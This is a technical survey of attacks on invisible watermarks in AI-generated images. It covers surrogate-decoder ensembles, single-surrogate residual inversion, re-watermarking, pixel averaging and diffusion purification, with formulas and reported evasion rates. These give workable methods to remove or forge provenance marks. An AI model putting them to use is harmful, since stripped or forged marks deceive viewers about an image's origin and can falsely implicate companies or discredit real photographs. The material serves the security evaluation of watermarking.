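# Removing and forging image watermarks with surrogate models trained on other data

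## How image watermarks are read, and what an attacker may lack

An invisible watermark is a signal that software can read in a picture but viewers cannot see. Companies that run AI image generators add watermarks to their pictures so that anyone can later check where a picture came from. The check is useful only if the watermark is hard to remove and hard to forge. Commercial generators learn from enormous image collections that their makers mostly keep private, so an attacker may never have seen the training data. That may not prevent either attack, because the watermark often comes from separate software with its own training set, and an attacker who knows nothing about the generator may still be able to guess a good deal about that software.

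Several of the largest AI providers now watermark their images. Google had put its watermark, SynthID, on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to its *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. OpenAI announced the same month that images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API would also carry SynthID (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao use it too, and Apple is due to follow, according to Simons (*Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, 2026). Meta puts its own watermark, Content Seal, which is not compatible with SynthID, in pictures from its Muse Image model (Engadget, *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video*). Microsoft's Paint and Photos apps embed an invisible identifier in AI-generated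 pictures, including those generated on the user's own computer (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content*).

European law also encourages watermarking. The transparency duties in the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Another law firm, Slaughter and May, says that signatories to a voluntary code of practice commit to using both imperceptible watermarks and digitally signed metadata. Watermarks are meant to survive a screenshot, which loses the metadata because it is stored in the file separately from the pixels.

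### Training an encoder and a decoder

Engineers designed older watermarking methods by hand, and ordinary JPEG compression could destroy the mark. Newer systems mostly use a pair of neural networks, as *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes. The watermark encoder takes an image and a message, which is a string of bits, and returns an image that looks the same. The watermark decoder takes an image and returns a string of bits. The residual is the encoder's output minus the original image, which is the watermark as it appears in the pixels.

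The two networks learn together. At each training step the encoder receives an image and a random message and produces a marked image. A layer between the networks then damages that image, perhaps by compressing it, cropping it or adding noise. The decoder has to recover the message from the damaged version. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, the account that Google DeepMind's engineers gave of their system, write the goal as an optimisation problem:

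$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,c,\tau}\left[\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x,c))),\,c\big)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\big(x,f(x,c)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

Here *f* is the encoder, *g* the decoder, *x* the image, *c* the message and *τ* the random distortion. The loss *ℓ* grows as the decoder gets more bits wrong. The distance *d* measures how different the marked image looks from the original, and *ε* caps it. Lowering the cap makes the mark harder to see, but also harder to read and easier to break. A longer message makes it harder to keep the mark both invisible and readable. The SynthID variant that Google offers to partners fits 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

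The expectation in this recipe runs over *random* distortions, which matters a great deal to an attacker. The decoder learns to cope with the average crop or compression, but nothing in the formula prepares it for a change chosen to do the most harm. Engineers can write down a worst-case version of the problem, but Gowal and colleagues call it largely unsolved.

Training also doesn't involve the image generator. It needs images, random bits and a list of distortions. Google's engineers trained for images in general so that the same mark would work with models that did not exist yet. An attacker can train their own encoder and decoder in the same way, using a folder of ordinary photographs. Attacks through surrogate watermark networks start with this step.

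### Where the mark enters the picture

SynthID is a post-hoc watermark, meaning that an encoder makes a small change to the pixels after the generator finishes the image. The provider can switch the mark on or off without changing the generator, and can use one detector for every model it runs. However, the change always reduces image quality slightly.

Engineers can also build the mark into the generator's weights. Stable Signature (2023) first trains an encoder and decoder in the usual way, then keeps the decoder and fine-tunes the last stage of the image generator until every picture it produces decodes to one fixed message. The signal still ends up in the pixels, but someone who downloads the model has no separate watermarking step to skip.

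A semantic watermark is added even earlier, in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. The model removes this noise step by step until a picture appears, so a pattern in the noise shapes the picture's content. Tree-Ring puts a ring-shaped pattern into the frequencies of the noise. Gaussian Shading uses the message bits to influence which values the noise takes, while keeping the usual statistics of the noise as a whole. To read a semantic watermark, the detector runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern there. This is slow and requires a diffusion model. An attacker can also run a diffusion model backwards, and attacks on semantic watermarks do so with a substitute for the provider's model.

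Terminology varies across the literature. Gowal and colleagues use "ad-hoc" for every mark that arises during generation, whether through fine-tuning or through the noise. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls these marks "in-generation" and includes SynthID among them, which contradicts the engineers who built SynthID and are the more reliable source. The classification matters because a post-hoc mark has a residual that an attacker can hope to estimate and subtract, whereas a semantic mark changes what the picture shows.

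Cao and colleagues also argue that post-hoc marks are inherently more fragile, especially under geometric changes such as rotation. Google's own measurements are in tension with that claim. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in tests of the partner variant against the worst of a wide set of everyday transformations, the detector still caught 99.72% of marked images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unmarked ones. Those tests did not measure resistance to deliberate attacks, though.

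### How many matching bits make a watermark

A decoder returns bits for any image, including one with no watermark. Detection therefore requires a threshold for how many bits must match the provider's message before chance becomes an implausible explanation. The share of bits that match is called the bit accuracy, and it should be around 0.5 for an unmarked image.

Take a message of 30 bits, and suppose that on an unmarked image each decoded bit matches with probability one half, independently of the others. The decoder's output is then like 30 coin tosses, with 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 equally likely results. The number of results that match the message in at least 26 places is

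$$\binom{30}{26}+\binom{30}{27}+\binom{30}{28}+\binom{30}{29}+\binom{30}{30}=27{,}405+4{,}060+435+30+1=31{,}931,$$

which is about 3 in 100,000. Many detectors use a two-sided test and also flag images with 4 or fewer matches. By symmetry that doubles the figure to about 6 false alarms per 100,000 unmarked images. Lower the bar by a single bit, to 25 or more matches and 5 or fewer, and the rate jumps to about 32 per 100,000. A provider that tolerates at most 1 false alarm in 10,000 must therefore set the bar at 26. Hu and colleagues state the same rule as a bit accuracy that has to exceed about 0.83, which is 25 out of 30.

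The detector also flags an image when almost every bit is wrong, because an unmarked image is as unlikely to miss all 30 bits as to match all 30. A near-total mismatch is a sign that someone pushed the decoder towards the opposite message and overshot. To strip the watermark, an attacker must leave between 5 and 25 bits matching.

If the detector would otherwise read all 30 bits correctly, an attacker needs to flip only five to evade it. With a 100-bit message and the same tolerance for false alarms, the detector requires 70 matches, so the attacker has to flip 31 bits. An attack that leaves bit accuracy at 0.8 therefore evades the 30-bit detector (24 matches) but not the 100-bit one (80 matches). Papers often report an evasion rate, the share of attacked images that the detector no longer flags. Comparing these rates tells readers little unless the message lengths and thresholds are similar.

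The coin-toss assumption is questionable because, on unmarked images, real decoders may output 1 for some bits far more often than half the time, or produce bits that are correlated with each other. Gowal and colleagues warn that fair coins are usually a poor model, so the true false-alarm rate can differ from the calculated one. For SynthID, which has a detection score separate from its message, they instead compare a new image's score with the scores of a large set of images known to be unmarked. If *n* is the size of that set and *k* of its images score at least as high as the new one, the new image gets the value (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1), and the detector flags it when this value is small enough. Reaching a value of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 unmarked images.

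Rijo writes that Google counts about a million verification requests a day. A detector with the 30-bit threshold above would still wrongly flag about 60 out of a million unmarked images.

### Removal, forgery and access to the detector

Removal keeps a detector from finding the watermark in a marked image, so a synthetic picture can pass for a photograph. Forgery makes the detector find a watermark in an image the provider never marked. A forger could discredit a genuine photograph of a crime by making it look AI-generated, or falsely attribute an offensive picture to a company whose system didn't produce it.

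Forgery may be more damaging than removal, because Google and OpenAI treat a positive result as stronger evidence than a negative one, and a forger fakes the positive result. Google's portal returns "detected" or "not detected", and according to its help page, "not detected" does not rule out AI. OpenAI also draws no firm conclusion when it finds nothing. Meta, however, tells users that a negative result makes it unlikely that its AI app or website processed the picture, so removal can mislead users more there.

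Watermarks can also be lost without an attacker. Meta advertised its Content Seal watermark as surviving cropping, but Sarwar (2026), in *Meta's detection tool fails to identify photos generated by its own Muse*, reports that Reuters found the company's detector missed more than half of the Muse Image pictures after they were cropped. Cao and colleagues use "robustness" to mean both survival under such changes and resistance to removal, and reserve "security" for resistance to forgery and misuse.

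The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on the attacker's access to the detector. With white-box access, the attacker has the decoder and can compute which pixel changes flip which bits, so small changes are enough. This is the normal situation for open-source watermarks, such as those Meta publishes in its Meta Seal collection.

With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images to the detector and see its answers. A typical attack starts with a copy of the image altered so heavily that the detector finds no watermark. It then moves the copy back towards the original in small steps, checking after each one that the detector still finds no watermark, which takes many queries.

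No-box access means having neither the decoder nor a detection service. In 2024, Hu and colleagues justified studying this case by arguing that providers might keep their detectors private or open them only to trusted customers. That argument is out of date for SynthID, because Google opened its detector to anyone with a login in October 2026. OpenAI also has a public checker and, since July, a programming interface for verification. These services can still restrict use. Google's portal has daily limits and bans automated bulk checks, and Meta's tool cut off Engadget's reporter after a handful of images. A few queries a day are too few for a step-by-step search, but they are enough to check whether an attack prepared in advance has worked, which a no-box attacker cannot do.

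### Why success means nothing without image quality

Attack results are meaningful only alongside a measure of how much of the picture survived. Without a limit on changes to the picture, an attacker can evade every watermark detector by submitting a plain black square, and can succeed at forgery by replacing the target image with one that the provider really marked.

Three measures dominate. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared difference between the pixel values of two images (MSE) and puts it on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

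$$\text{PSNR}=10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

PSNR is about 48 decibels if every pixel value is off by 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and about 34 if every value is off by 5. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and reaches 1 for identical images. LPIPS feeds both images to a pretrained neural network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ, so a lower value means a closer match.

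All of these image-quality measures can mislead. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel sharply lowers its PSNR, though no viewer would notice the change. An attack that slightly redraws a face may score well and still ruin the picture for anyone who knows the person. Gowal and colleagues use PSNR and SSIM only for rough comparisons between versions of their system. They prefer these to learned measures such as LPIPS, which were developed on natural photographs, because generated images often look quite different. They rely on people for the final judgement. In their internal tests, colleagues see the marked and unmarked versions side by side and try to pick the marked one, and the team aims for a success rate within ten percentage points of chance.

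An attacker can accept lower image quality than a provider can. The provider must keep its watermark invisible to a demanding customer viewing the image at full size, while a propagandist needs only a picture that looks convincing on a phone.

### Six things an attacker may lack

Attackers without the real decoder often use a surrogate model, a network they train or download to replace the part of the system they cannot access. How good the surrogate is depends on what else they have. It helps to distinguish six things an attacker may lack, because papers that claim a "realistic" attacker often differ on which ones are missing.

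1. The generator's training data, meaning the images from which the generator learned to make pictures. For a post-hoc watermark these matter only indirectly, through their influence on what the generator's pictures look like.

2. Marked outputs of the generator. Anyone with an account can usually make some, and more circulate online. The number matters: an attacker may have thousands from which to learn, or only the one picture they want to alter.

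3. Clean images from the same generator. A provider that marks everything releases none. The most valuable find would be the same picture with and without its mark, because subtracting one from the other gives the residual exactly, and Gowal and colleagues say that such pairs make attacks on post-hoc systems significantly easier. Companies that buy watermarking as a service do hold both versions.

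4. The watermark network's training images. The encoder and decoder learned from these, and they can be entirely different from the images that trained the generator. Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not have them and must use some other collection.

5. The watermarking method: the kind of mark, the design of the networks and the length of the message. Some methods are public. Others are half public, like Content Seal, where Meta has released open-source versions but keeps the one in Muse Image to itself. Hu and colleagues got their attack to work with surrogates that differed from the target in method and design, yet they leave open how it would fare against a completely new kind of watermark.

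6. The key or the message. Cao and colleagues separate the two. The message is the content, for example an identifier for the model or the user, while the key is a secret number that determines how the encoder turns the message into a signal. A well-designed system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. Removal requires neither key nor message, since enough wrong bits will do. A forger has to produce a mark that decodes to the right message, and must either know that message or carry the mark over from a genuine marked image.

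The term "out-of-distribution" is often ambiguous. Researchers use it when the attacker's images come from a different source than the target's, but the target may be either the generator or the watermark network, and the two can be trained on different data. Suppose an attacker trains a surrogate on street photographs and uses it to remove the watermark from AI-generated watercolours. The photographs are nothing like the generator's output, but they may closely resemble the watermark network's training data if the provider also trained its encoder and decoder on photographs.

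## Surrogate watermark networks and transferred perturbations

In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks the provider's decoder trains a substitute, finds small pixel changes that flip the bits it outputs, and hopes the same changes will disrupt the real one. Such attacks often work on image classifiers, but early attempts against watermarks made by neural networks achieved little. Those attempts used a single surrogate decoder or ordinary classifiers. Hu and colleagues (ICLR 2025) had much more success by training up to 100 surrogates.

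### One perturbation for many decoders

The attacker draws many random subsets from a collection of images and trains one encoder and decoder on each. The networks differ because the subsets do, and the attacker can vary them further by changing their architecture or message length. Training includes random distortions, as a provider's training would. After training, the attack needs only the decoders.

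Next, the attacker runs every surrogate decoder on the marked picture. The surrogates weren't trained on the provider's watermark, so they can't be expected to output the provider's message, but the attack doesn't need it. The attacker then tries to alter the picture so that every bit of each surrogate's original output flips. If one small change can do this to dozens of different decoders, it may also flip many bits in a decoder outside the group.

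Hu and colleagues also tried random messages as the goal, either a different one for each surrogate or the same one for all. The inverted message worked better, with fewer surrogates and smaller changes to the image. They attribute this to some bits hardly responding to pixel changes. A random goal fixes in advance which bits have to flip, including some of these unresponsive ones. With the inverted goal, every flip is progress, so the search can start with the bits that flip easily and stop before it reaches the rest.

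Written out for the inverted goal, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(S_i(x_w+\delta),\,1-S_i(x_w)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty<r,\qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{BA}\big(S_i(x_w+\delta),\,1-S_i(x_w)\big)>1-\epsilon$$

Here *x_w* is the watermarked image, *δ* is the perturbation, and *S_i* is one of the *m* surrogate decoders. The loss *ℓ* measures how far a surrogate's output is from its target, and BA is the bit accuracy against that target. The first constraint limits the change in any pixel value to *r*. The second requires the surrogates' outputs to match their targets on nearly all bits, with *ε* as the allowed shortfall.

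The search begins with no perturbation. At each step, the attacker computes how every pixel should change to lower the average loss, adjusts the perturbation slightly in that direction, and scales it down if it exceeds the cap. The search ends as soon as enough bits have flipped. Stopping early keeps the image closer to the original and reduces the risk of flipping so many bits that a two-sided detector flags the image.

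Optimising against all the decoders together is essential. Hu and colleagues also tested a simpler version, which finds a separate perturbation for each surrogate and then takes the mean or median, but it failed to evade the detector. They think averaging destroys the patterns that made each perturbation effective.

### What the theorem bounds

Hu and colleagues also prove a theorem about the real decoder. For each bit of the message, it gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the decoder still reads the bit correctly after the attack. Let *β* be the probability that it read the bit correctly before the attack. Let *p* be the probability that the perturbation flips its reading, given which surrogates flipped theirs. Then

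$$\max(\beta-p,\,0)\ \le\ \Pr(\text{bit still correct})\ \le\ 1-|p+\beta-1|$$

Suppose the decoder was right 99% of the time before the attack and the perturbation flips its reading half the time (*p* = 0.5). The limits are then 0.49 and 0.51, which is close to chance. If the decoder was always right before the attack, both limits equal 1 − *p*, so for an accurate decoder the limits depend almost entirely on *p*.

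Hu and colleagues calculate *p* by taking the overall rate at which the perturbation flips the real decoder's bit and multiplying it by one factor per surrogate. The factor is above 1 if that surrogate's behaviour makes a flip more likely and below 1 if it makes a flip less likely. Multiplying the factors assumes that the surrogates behave independently, which roughly held in a statistical test on 100 pairs of them. The proof also assumes that each bit of the real decoder depends only on the bit in the same position in each surrogate. This is a strange assumption, since nothing in the training links bits in the same position across separately trained networks. Still, the measured bit accuracy mostly fell between the limits. If the provider's message is longer than the surrogates', the limits for the extra bits are 0 and 1, so the theorem gives no information about them.

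The theorem does not guarantee success against an unfamiliar watermark, because the factors depend on how similarly the surrogates and the real decoder behave. If the surrogates' flips carry no information about the real decoder's, every factor is 1 and the surrogates do not improve the prediction. Whether the networks are similar enough has to be tested by experiment. Hu and colleagues measured the similarity by running the real decoder on 1,000 images. *The Efficacy of Transfer-based No-box Attacks on Image Watermarking* (Wu and Chandrasekaran, 2024) points out that a no-box attacker cannot do this.

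### How well the attack worked

Hu and colleagues trained their surrogates on 10,000 images from OpenAI's DALL-E 2. They trained the target networks on 10,000 images from either Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, and attacked another 1,000 from each. All the images were 128 by 128 pixels, far smaller than those a commercial service produces. Most of the surrogates used HiDDeN, a 2018 design with a convolutional encoder and decoder, and embedded 30-bit watermarks. The targets also used HiDDeN, with either the same convolutional decoder or a deeper ResNet decoder, and embedded watermarks of 20, 30 or 64 bits.

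With 100 surrogates, more than 85% of the attacked pictures evaded the detector in every combination. The plain 30-bit target was the easiest, and 40 surrogates were enough for complete evasion. For this target, the largest change to any pixel value in each picture averaged 9% of the full range, or about 23 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The 30-bit ResNet target took 60 surrogates and a largest change averaging 14%. The 64-bit ResNet target took 100 surrogates and a largest change averaging 15% to reach 85% evasion. Average SSIM stayed above 0.92. The attack is slow, taking about three minutes per picture on one graphics processor.

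The surrogates were trained on a different generator's pictures than the target watermark networks were, so they were out-of-distribution in that sense. The shift was mild, however, because all three collections contain AI-generated pictures that people requested with text prompts, and they probably share many subjects and styles. The experiment doesn't show how well surrogates trained on X-rays or satellite photographs would work.

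Hu and colleagues then varied the watermarking method, using HiDDeN for half the surrogates and StegaStamp, a watermark designed to survive printing and rephotographing, for the other half. With 100 surrogates, the evasion rate exceeded 77% against all five target methods: HiDDeN, StegaStamp, Stable Signature, and "smoothed" versions of the first two, which decode many noisy copies of the image and combine the results.

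Wu and Chandrasekaran object that the five target methods are closely related to the surrogates. HiDDeN and StegaStamp were among the surrogates, smoothing changes how a decoder is used but keeps the underlying network, and Stable Signature relies on a HiDDeN decoder. Because every target was related to a network in the attacker's ensemble, the experiment can't show which half of the ensemble was responsible for the results.

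### Different images or a different method

To separate the two kinds of mismatch, Wu and Chandrasekaran used the surrogates that Hu and colleagues had shared, all HiDDeN networks, to attack three other methods: StegaStamp, RivaGAN (a watermark developed for video) and MBRS, which follows HiDDeN's general plan but trains with a mixture of real and simulated JPEG compression. The attack failed on all three, evading detection at most 21.1% of the time. With 50 surrogates, it had evaded a HiDDeN target 99.8% of the time.

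Message length does not seem to explain why some targets resisted. StegaStamp, with 100 bits, and the main MBRS target, with 64, carried longer messages than a 30-bit HiDDeN target, but RivaGAN also resisted with only 32 bits. Hu and colleagues had also successfully attacked 64-bit HiDDeN targets.

The MBRS test is the most informative because Wu and Chandrasekaran retrained that network to resemble the surrogates as closely as they could, and the attack still failed. They used the same DALL-E 2 training images, image size and kinds of noise. They could not match the message length because the MBRS architecture only allows certain lengths, so they used 64 bits, the nearest practical one.

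| Target network | Target's training images | Same images as the surrogates? | Same method as the surrogates? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | Stable Diffusion pictures | No | Yes | 99.8% evaded |
| MBRS, retrained | DALL-E 2 pictures | Yes | No | Attack failed |
| MBRS, original | Photographs | No | No | Attack failed |
| StegaStamp | Flickr photographs | No | No | Attack failed |
| RivaGAN | Film clips | No | No | Attack failed |

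In the first two rows, the attack worked almost every time when only the images differed and failed when only the method differed. So for this attack, a mismatch in method matters much more than a mismatch in images, at least when the images differ as little as the outputs of two generators do. In the last three rows both differed, so those results cannot separate the two effects.

Wu and Chandrasekaran attribute the failure on StegaStamp to the design of the encoders. HiDDeN does most of its processing on the picture before it adds the message, while StegaStamp does most of it afterwards and has many shortcut connections between layers. Such choices presumably affect the hidden pattern's appearance more than the subject of the training pictures does. Wu and Chandrasekaran stopped at 50 surrogates, half of Hu and colleagues' maximum, because the attack became too slow, so a larger HiDDeN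 ensemble might have done somewhat better.

One result from Hu and colleagues seems to contradict this conclusion. Their learned surrogates also defeated DWT-DCT, a hand-designed watermark that splits the image into frequency bands and alters selected values in them. The attack needed more surrogates than usual but reached high evasion rates. MBRS resembles HiDDeN far more than DWT-DCT does, so if general similarity between networks explained the attack's success, MBRS should have been easier to defeat.

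More likely, the attack worked because DWT-DCT is fragile, like other hand-designed watermarks. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 32 watermarking methods and 34 attacks, places it among the least robust. A large enough perturbation of almost any kind might have broken it. Comparing the attack with random noise of the same size would test this. Success against one weak watermark is also little evidence that the attack transfers to strong ones.

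Hu and colleagues suggest designing an entirely new kind of watermark and keeping it secret, because their attack might fail against it. This defence might work for a while, but its security would depend on hiding the method as well as the key.

### One surrogate and no optimisation

Wu and Chandrasekaran also asked whether the attacker needs the expensive search when the method does match. Their alternative, which they call optimisation-free transfer, uses the surrogate's encoder as well as its decoder:

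1. The surrogate decoder reads a message from the marked picture.
2. The attacker inverts every bit of that message.
3. The surrogate encoder writes the inverted message into the picture.
4. The attacker subtracts the marked picture from the result to get the surrogate's residual, trims any values that exceed the cap, and adds what is left to the marked picture.

With several surrogates the attacker can average the residuals, but Wu and Chandrasekaran found that one was enough. They compared the two attacks on HiDDeN targets with two decoder designs, three message lengths and two sets of training images. In 11 of these 12 configurations, the single surrogate did as well as or better than Hu and colleagues' attack with 50 surrogates. Hu and colleagues' attack did slightly better in the other configuration, a 20-bit ResNet target trained on Stable Diffusion images. The new attack processed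 1,000 images in under half a second, while Hu and colleagues' optimised attack took about 42 minutes.

It harms the picture more, though, with an average LPIPS of 0.077 in the main comparison, compared with 0.018 for the optimised attack. Results also varied noticeably among the ten versions of the surrogate that Wu and Chandrasekaran tried, and an attacker without a detector would not know whether they had a good one. The single surrogate also failed against StegaStamp, RivaGAN and MBRS.

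One surrogate is enough here, whereas Hu and colleagues' search achieved almost nothing with fewer than five. This may be because a search against a single decoder finds weaknesses specific to that decoder. An encoder's residual, by contrast, is an actual watermark, and networks of the same design probably put their watermarks in similar places.

After the attack, the target's bit accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.50, so the surrogate's inverted message had scrambled the target's decoded message without inverting it. Perhaps the inversion doesn't matter, and any second watermark of the same kind would work.

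### Two verdicts on diffusion purification

The two papers report conflicting results for diffusion purification, an attack that adds noise to an image and then cleans it up with a diffusion model. Hu and colleagues report low evasion rates, while Wu and Chandrasekaran report rates up to 100%.

They allowed it different amounts of damage. Hu and colleagues held purification to an average SSIM of 0.9, close to that of their own attack with 100 surrogates. Wu and Chandrasekaran ran it at four noise strengths with no limit on quality:

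| Attack on a HiDDeN target | Evasion rate | Average LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 surrogates, optimised | 99.8% | 0.018 |
| One surrogate, no optimisation, capped | 100% | 0.077 |
| Purification, lightest | 69.0% | 0.080 |
| Purification, second strength | 97.4% | 0.124 |
| Purification, third strength | 100% | 0.162 |
| Purification, strongest | 100% | 0.192 |

Purification can remove a HiDDeN mark, but it alters the picture more than the surrogate attacks do. At its lightest strength, purification had nearly the same LPIPS as the single-surrogate attack but evaded detection 69% of the time, compared with 100% for the surrogate. In both papers, the surrogate attacks did better at similar image quality. Purification's evasion rates were low in one paper and 69% in the other, but the papers used different quality measures and may have targeted different networks. Abud and colleagues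 also found this kind of purification relatively weak when they averaged over many watermarks.

Purification needs no surrogate of the watermark, so an attacker facing an unknown method can still try it. These tests don't show this advantage because their HiDDeN targets suited the surrogates.

### Adding a second watermark

If one encoder's residual can scramble another's message, an attacker may be able to download a public encoder and watermark the image again, without training anything. Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) tested this in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* on eight watermarking methods, adding a second watermark with a random message from each of six post-hoc methods.

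They present re-watermarking as a generic way to remove a watermark, but their results depend heavily on which watermark is added. For post-hoc watermarks, applying the same method a second time consistently did the most damage. On MS-COCO photographs, this cut bit accuracy from above 0.99 to 0.51 for Pixel Seal and 0.52 for Video Seal. The detectors then found only 3% and 5% of the marks, even at a false-positive rate of 1%, which makes evasion harder than the stricter thresholds common elsewhere. For StegaStamp, bit accuracy fell to 0.59, and the detector still found 22% of the marks.

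Two methods were more resistant. RoSteALS hides its message in the compressed code that an image autoencoder produces. Its bit accuracy fell only to 0.75, and its detector still recognised 99% of the pictures. A provider could therefore still establish that a picture carried its mark, but could not recover the identifier inside, because the error-correcting code needs roughly 90% of the bits to be correct. For WAM, another learned watermark, bit accuracy fell to 0.71 and the detector still recognised 86% of the pictures.

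The main success in attacking one watermarking method with another was ZoDiac, which maps a finished picture back into a diffusion model's internal representation, writes a ring pattern there and rebuilds the picture. It defeated both Stable Signature and Tree-Ring, while the other five watermarks had limited effect on them. Bulychev and colleagues' own comparisons suggest that neither result shows transfer between unrelated methods. Regenerating the picture without adding a second watermark defeated Stable Signature just as well. The detector still found Tree-Ring more than 92% of the time after regeneration, against 28% after ZoDiac. But Tree-Ring also uses a ring pattern, and the two methods are similar enough that a classifier trained to tell watermarks apart often confuses them.

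Abud and colleagues ran a larger version of the test, with 26 post-hoc methods as attackers and 32 methods as victims. Most post-hoc marks stayed readable after a different method added its mark, but most failed when the same method was applied again. Some pairs were asymmetric. For example, the neural watermark PIMoG erased the hand-designed DWT-DCT-SVD mark, which barely affected PIMoG. Marks that the generator builds into the image were almost immune to overwriting.

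Stable Signature shares its decoder with a version of HiDDeN, yet its watermark survived when Abud and colleagues added that HiDDeN watermark on top. Hu and colleagues had already defeated it with a perturbation optimised using an ensemble. A related encoder therefore doesn't guarantee success, and optimising a perturbation may still be worth the effort when a ready-made residual fails.

Evidence is mixed on whether a secret key protects a watermark from being overwritten. Abud and colleagues found that keyed watermarks can survive the addition of a second copy with a different key. But *FiLM-CAM* (2026), which introduces a keyed watermark, reports that adding a second mark with a different key reduced the first mark's bit accuracy from 0.99 to 0.53. In the same experiment, overwriting Pixel Seal, TrustMark and InvisMark with a different message reduced their bit accuracy to between 0.50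 and 0.54. PSNR stayed above 39 decibels throughout, so the images looked much the same. The protection a key provides presumably depends on whether it changes where the signal is placed or only who can read it.

The new mark usually remains readable, which Bulychev and colleagues describe as a form of forgery. The attacker embeds their own message and can then dispute who made the picture, but this is weaker than forging the provider's mark.

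### How similar a surrogate has to be

Other work suggests that transfer weakens gradually as the surrogate becomes less like the target. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) studied generators that build a picture from a sequence of coded pieces. The watermark detectors for these generators need a network that turns the picture back into those pieces, and an attacker can use a substitute for that network. Both removal and forgery worked worst with an unrelated substitute, better with one of the same architecture, and best with an exact copy.

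*TetherMark* (2026) tested whether forgeries transfer between two dissimilar verifiers, which check whether a watermark belongs to the image carrying it. The attacker had full access to a public verifier and optimised images against it. A different verifier with a private key accepted only 5 of the 60 resulting images, and a longer search did not raise that number. The test was small, but its result is consistent with the failures on RivaGAN and MBRS.

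If unrelated watermarks interfere little, a provider can also use two of them. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) combined a semantic mark with a non-semantic one and found that the second disturbed the first only slightly. Neither of two removal attacks consistently erased both marks when used alone, but applying one after the other substantially weakened both. The second mark therefore made removal take more work but did not prevent it.

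An attacker who wants a close surrogate first has to know which watermarking method the provider uses. Wu and Chandrasekaran consider this knowledge unrealistic, since companies disclose little about their systems. Bulychev and colleagues show that public methods can be identified from the image alone. They trained a classifier on 500 images for each of eight watermarks, plus 500 unmarked images, all from a Stable Diffusion collection. It correctly classified 95.3% of new images from the same collection and 87.8% of images from MS-COCO, a dataset not used in its training.

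A mismatch between training and test images does matter in this task, mostly for recognising unmarked pictures. The classifier recognised 86% of unmarked pictures from the original collection, 66% from MS-COCO and only 7% from the newer generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures, it still recognised StegaStamp in every picture that carried it and Pixel Seal in 82% of those marked with it. Mistaking an unmarked picture for a marked one does little harm to a removal attack, because the attacker only adds an unnecessary watermark.

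The classifier can only assign an image to one of the nine classes it has learned, even if the image carries a private watermark such as SynthID. In that case, reapplying the predicted method would cover the existing watermark with a different one, which usually fails.

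## Learning the watermark from the generator's own outputs

An attacker who can't identify the watermarking method can still collect pictures that carry the mark. In principle, the watermark is whatever marked pictures share and unmarked pictures lack. But a provider that marks everything releases no clean pictures, so the attacker must get unmarked ones elsewhere. The two collections then differ in subject, style and colour as well as in the mark, and the success of these attacks depends largely on how they handle these other differences.

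### What an average contains

The simplest attack, described in *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?* (Yang, Ci and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024), averages a set of marked pictures pixel by pixel, does the same with a set of unmarked pictures, and subtracts the second average from the first. If the difference is a good estimate of the watermark, subtracting it from a marked picture removes the mark, and adding it to a clean picture forges one.

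Write each marked picture as *x_i* + *w_i*, where *x_i* is the picture without its mark and *w_i* is the residual, and let *u_i* be an unmarked picture from another source. At a given pixel position, let *μ_x* be the mean value across the generator's pictures, *μ_u* the mean across the unmarked ones, and *σ* the standard deviation in both collections. With *n* pictures of each kind, the difference between the averages is

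$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i+w_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i=\bar{w}+(\mu_x-\mu_u)+e$$

The attacker wants the average residual, *w̄*. The term in brackets is the difference between the two image populations, and *e* is sampling noise. An average of *n* independent values has variance *σ*²/*n*, and subtracting two such averages adds their variances, so the noise has a standard deviation of *σ*√(2/*n*). (This ignores variation in the residuals themselves, which is small by comparison.)

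If *σ* is 60 grey levels on the scale from 0 to 255, the noise is about 8.5 levels with 100 pictures of each kind and 1.2 levels with 5,000. DwtDctSvd, a hand-designed watermark in Yang and colleagues' tests, has a PSNR of 37.6 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 3.4 levels per pixel value. The noise at each pixel is therefore larger than the watermark with 100 pictures and much smaller with 5,000. But the population difference doesn't depend on *n*, so collecting more pictures doesn't average it out.

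An attacker who has the clean original of every marked picture doesn't have this problem, because *x_i* and *u_i* are identical and only *w̄* remains. Yang and colleagues call this paired version "greybox" and the unpaired version "blackbox", although neither uses a detector. Their unpaired tests used unmarked pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs.

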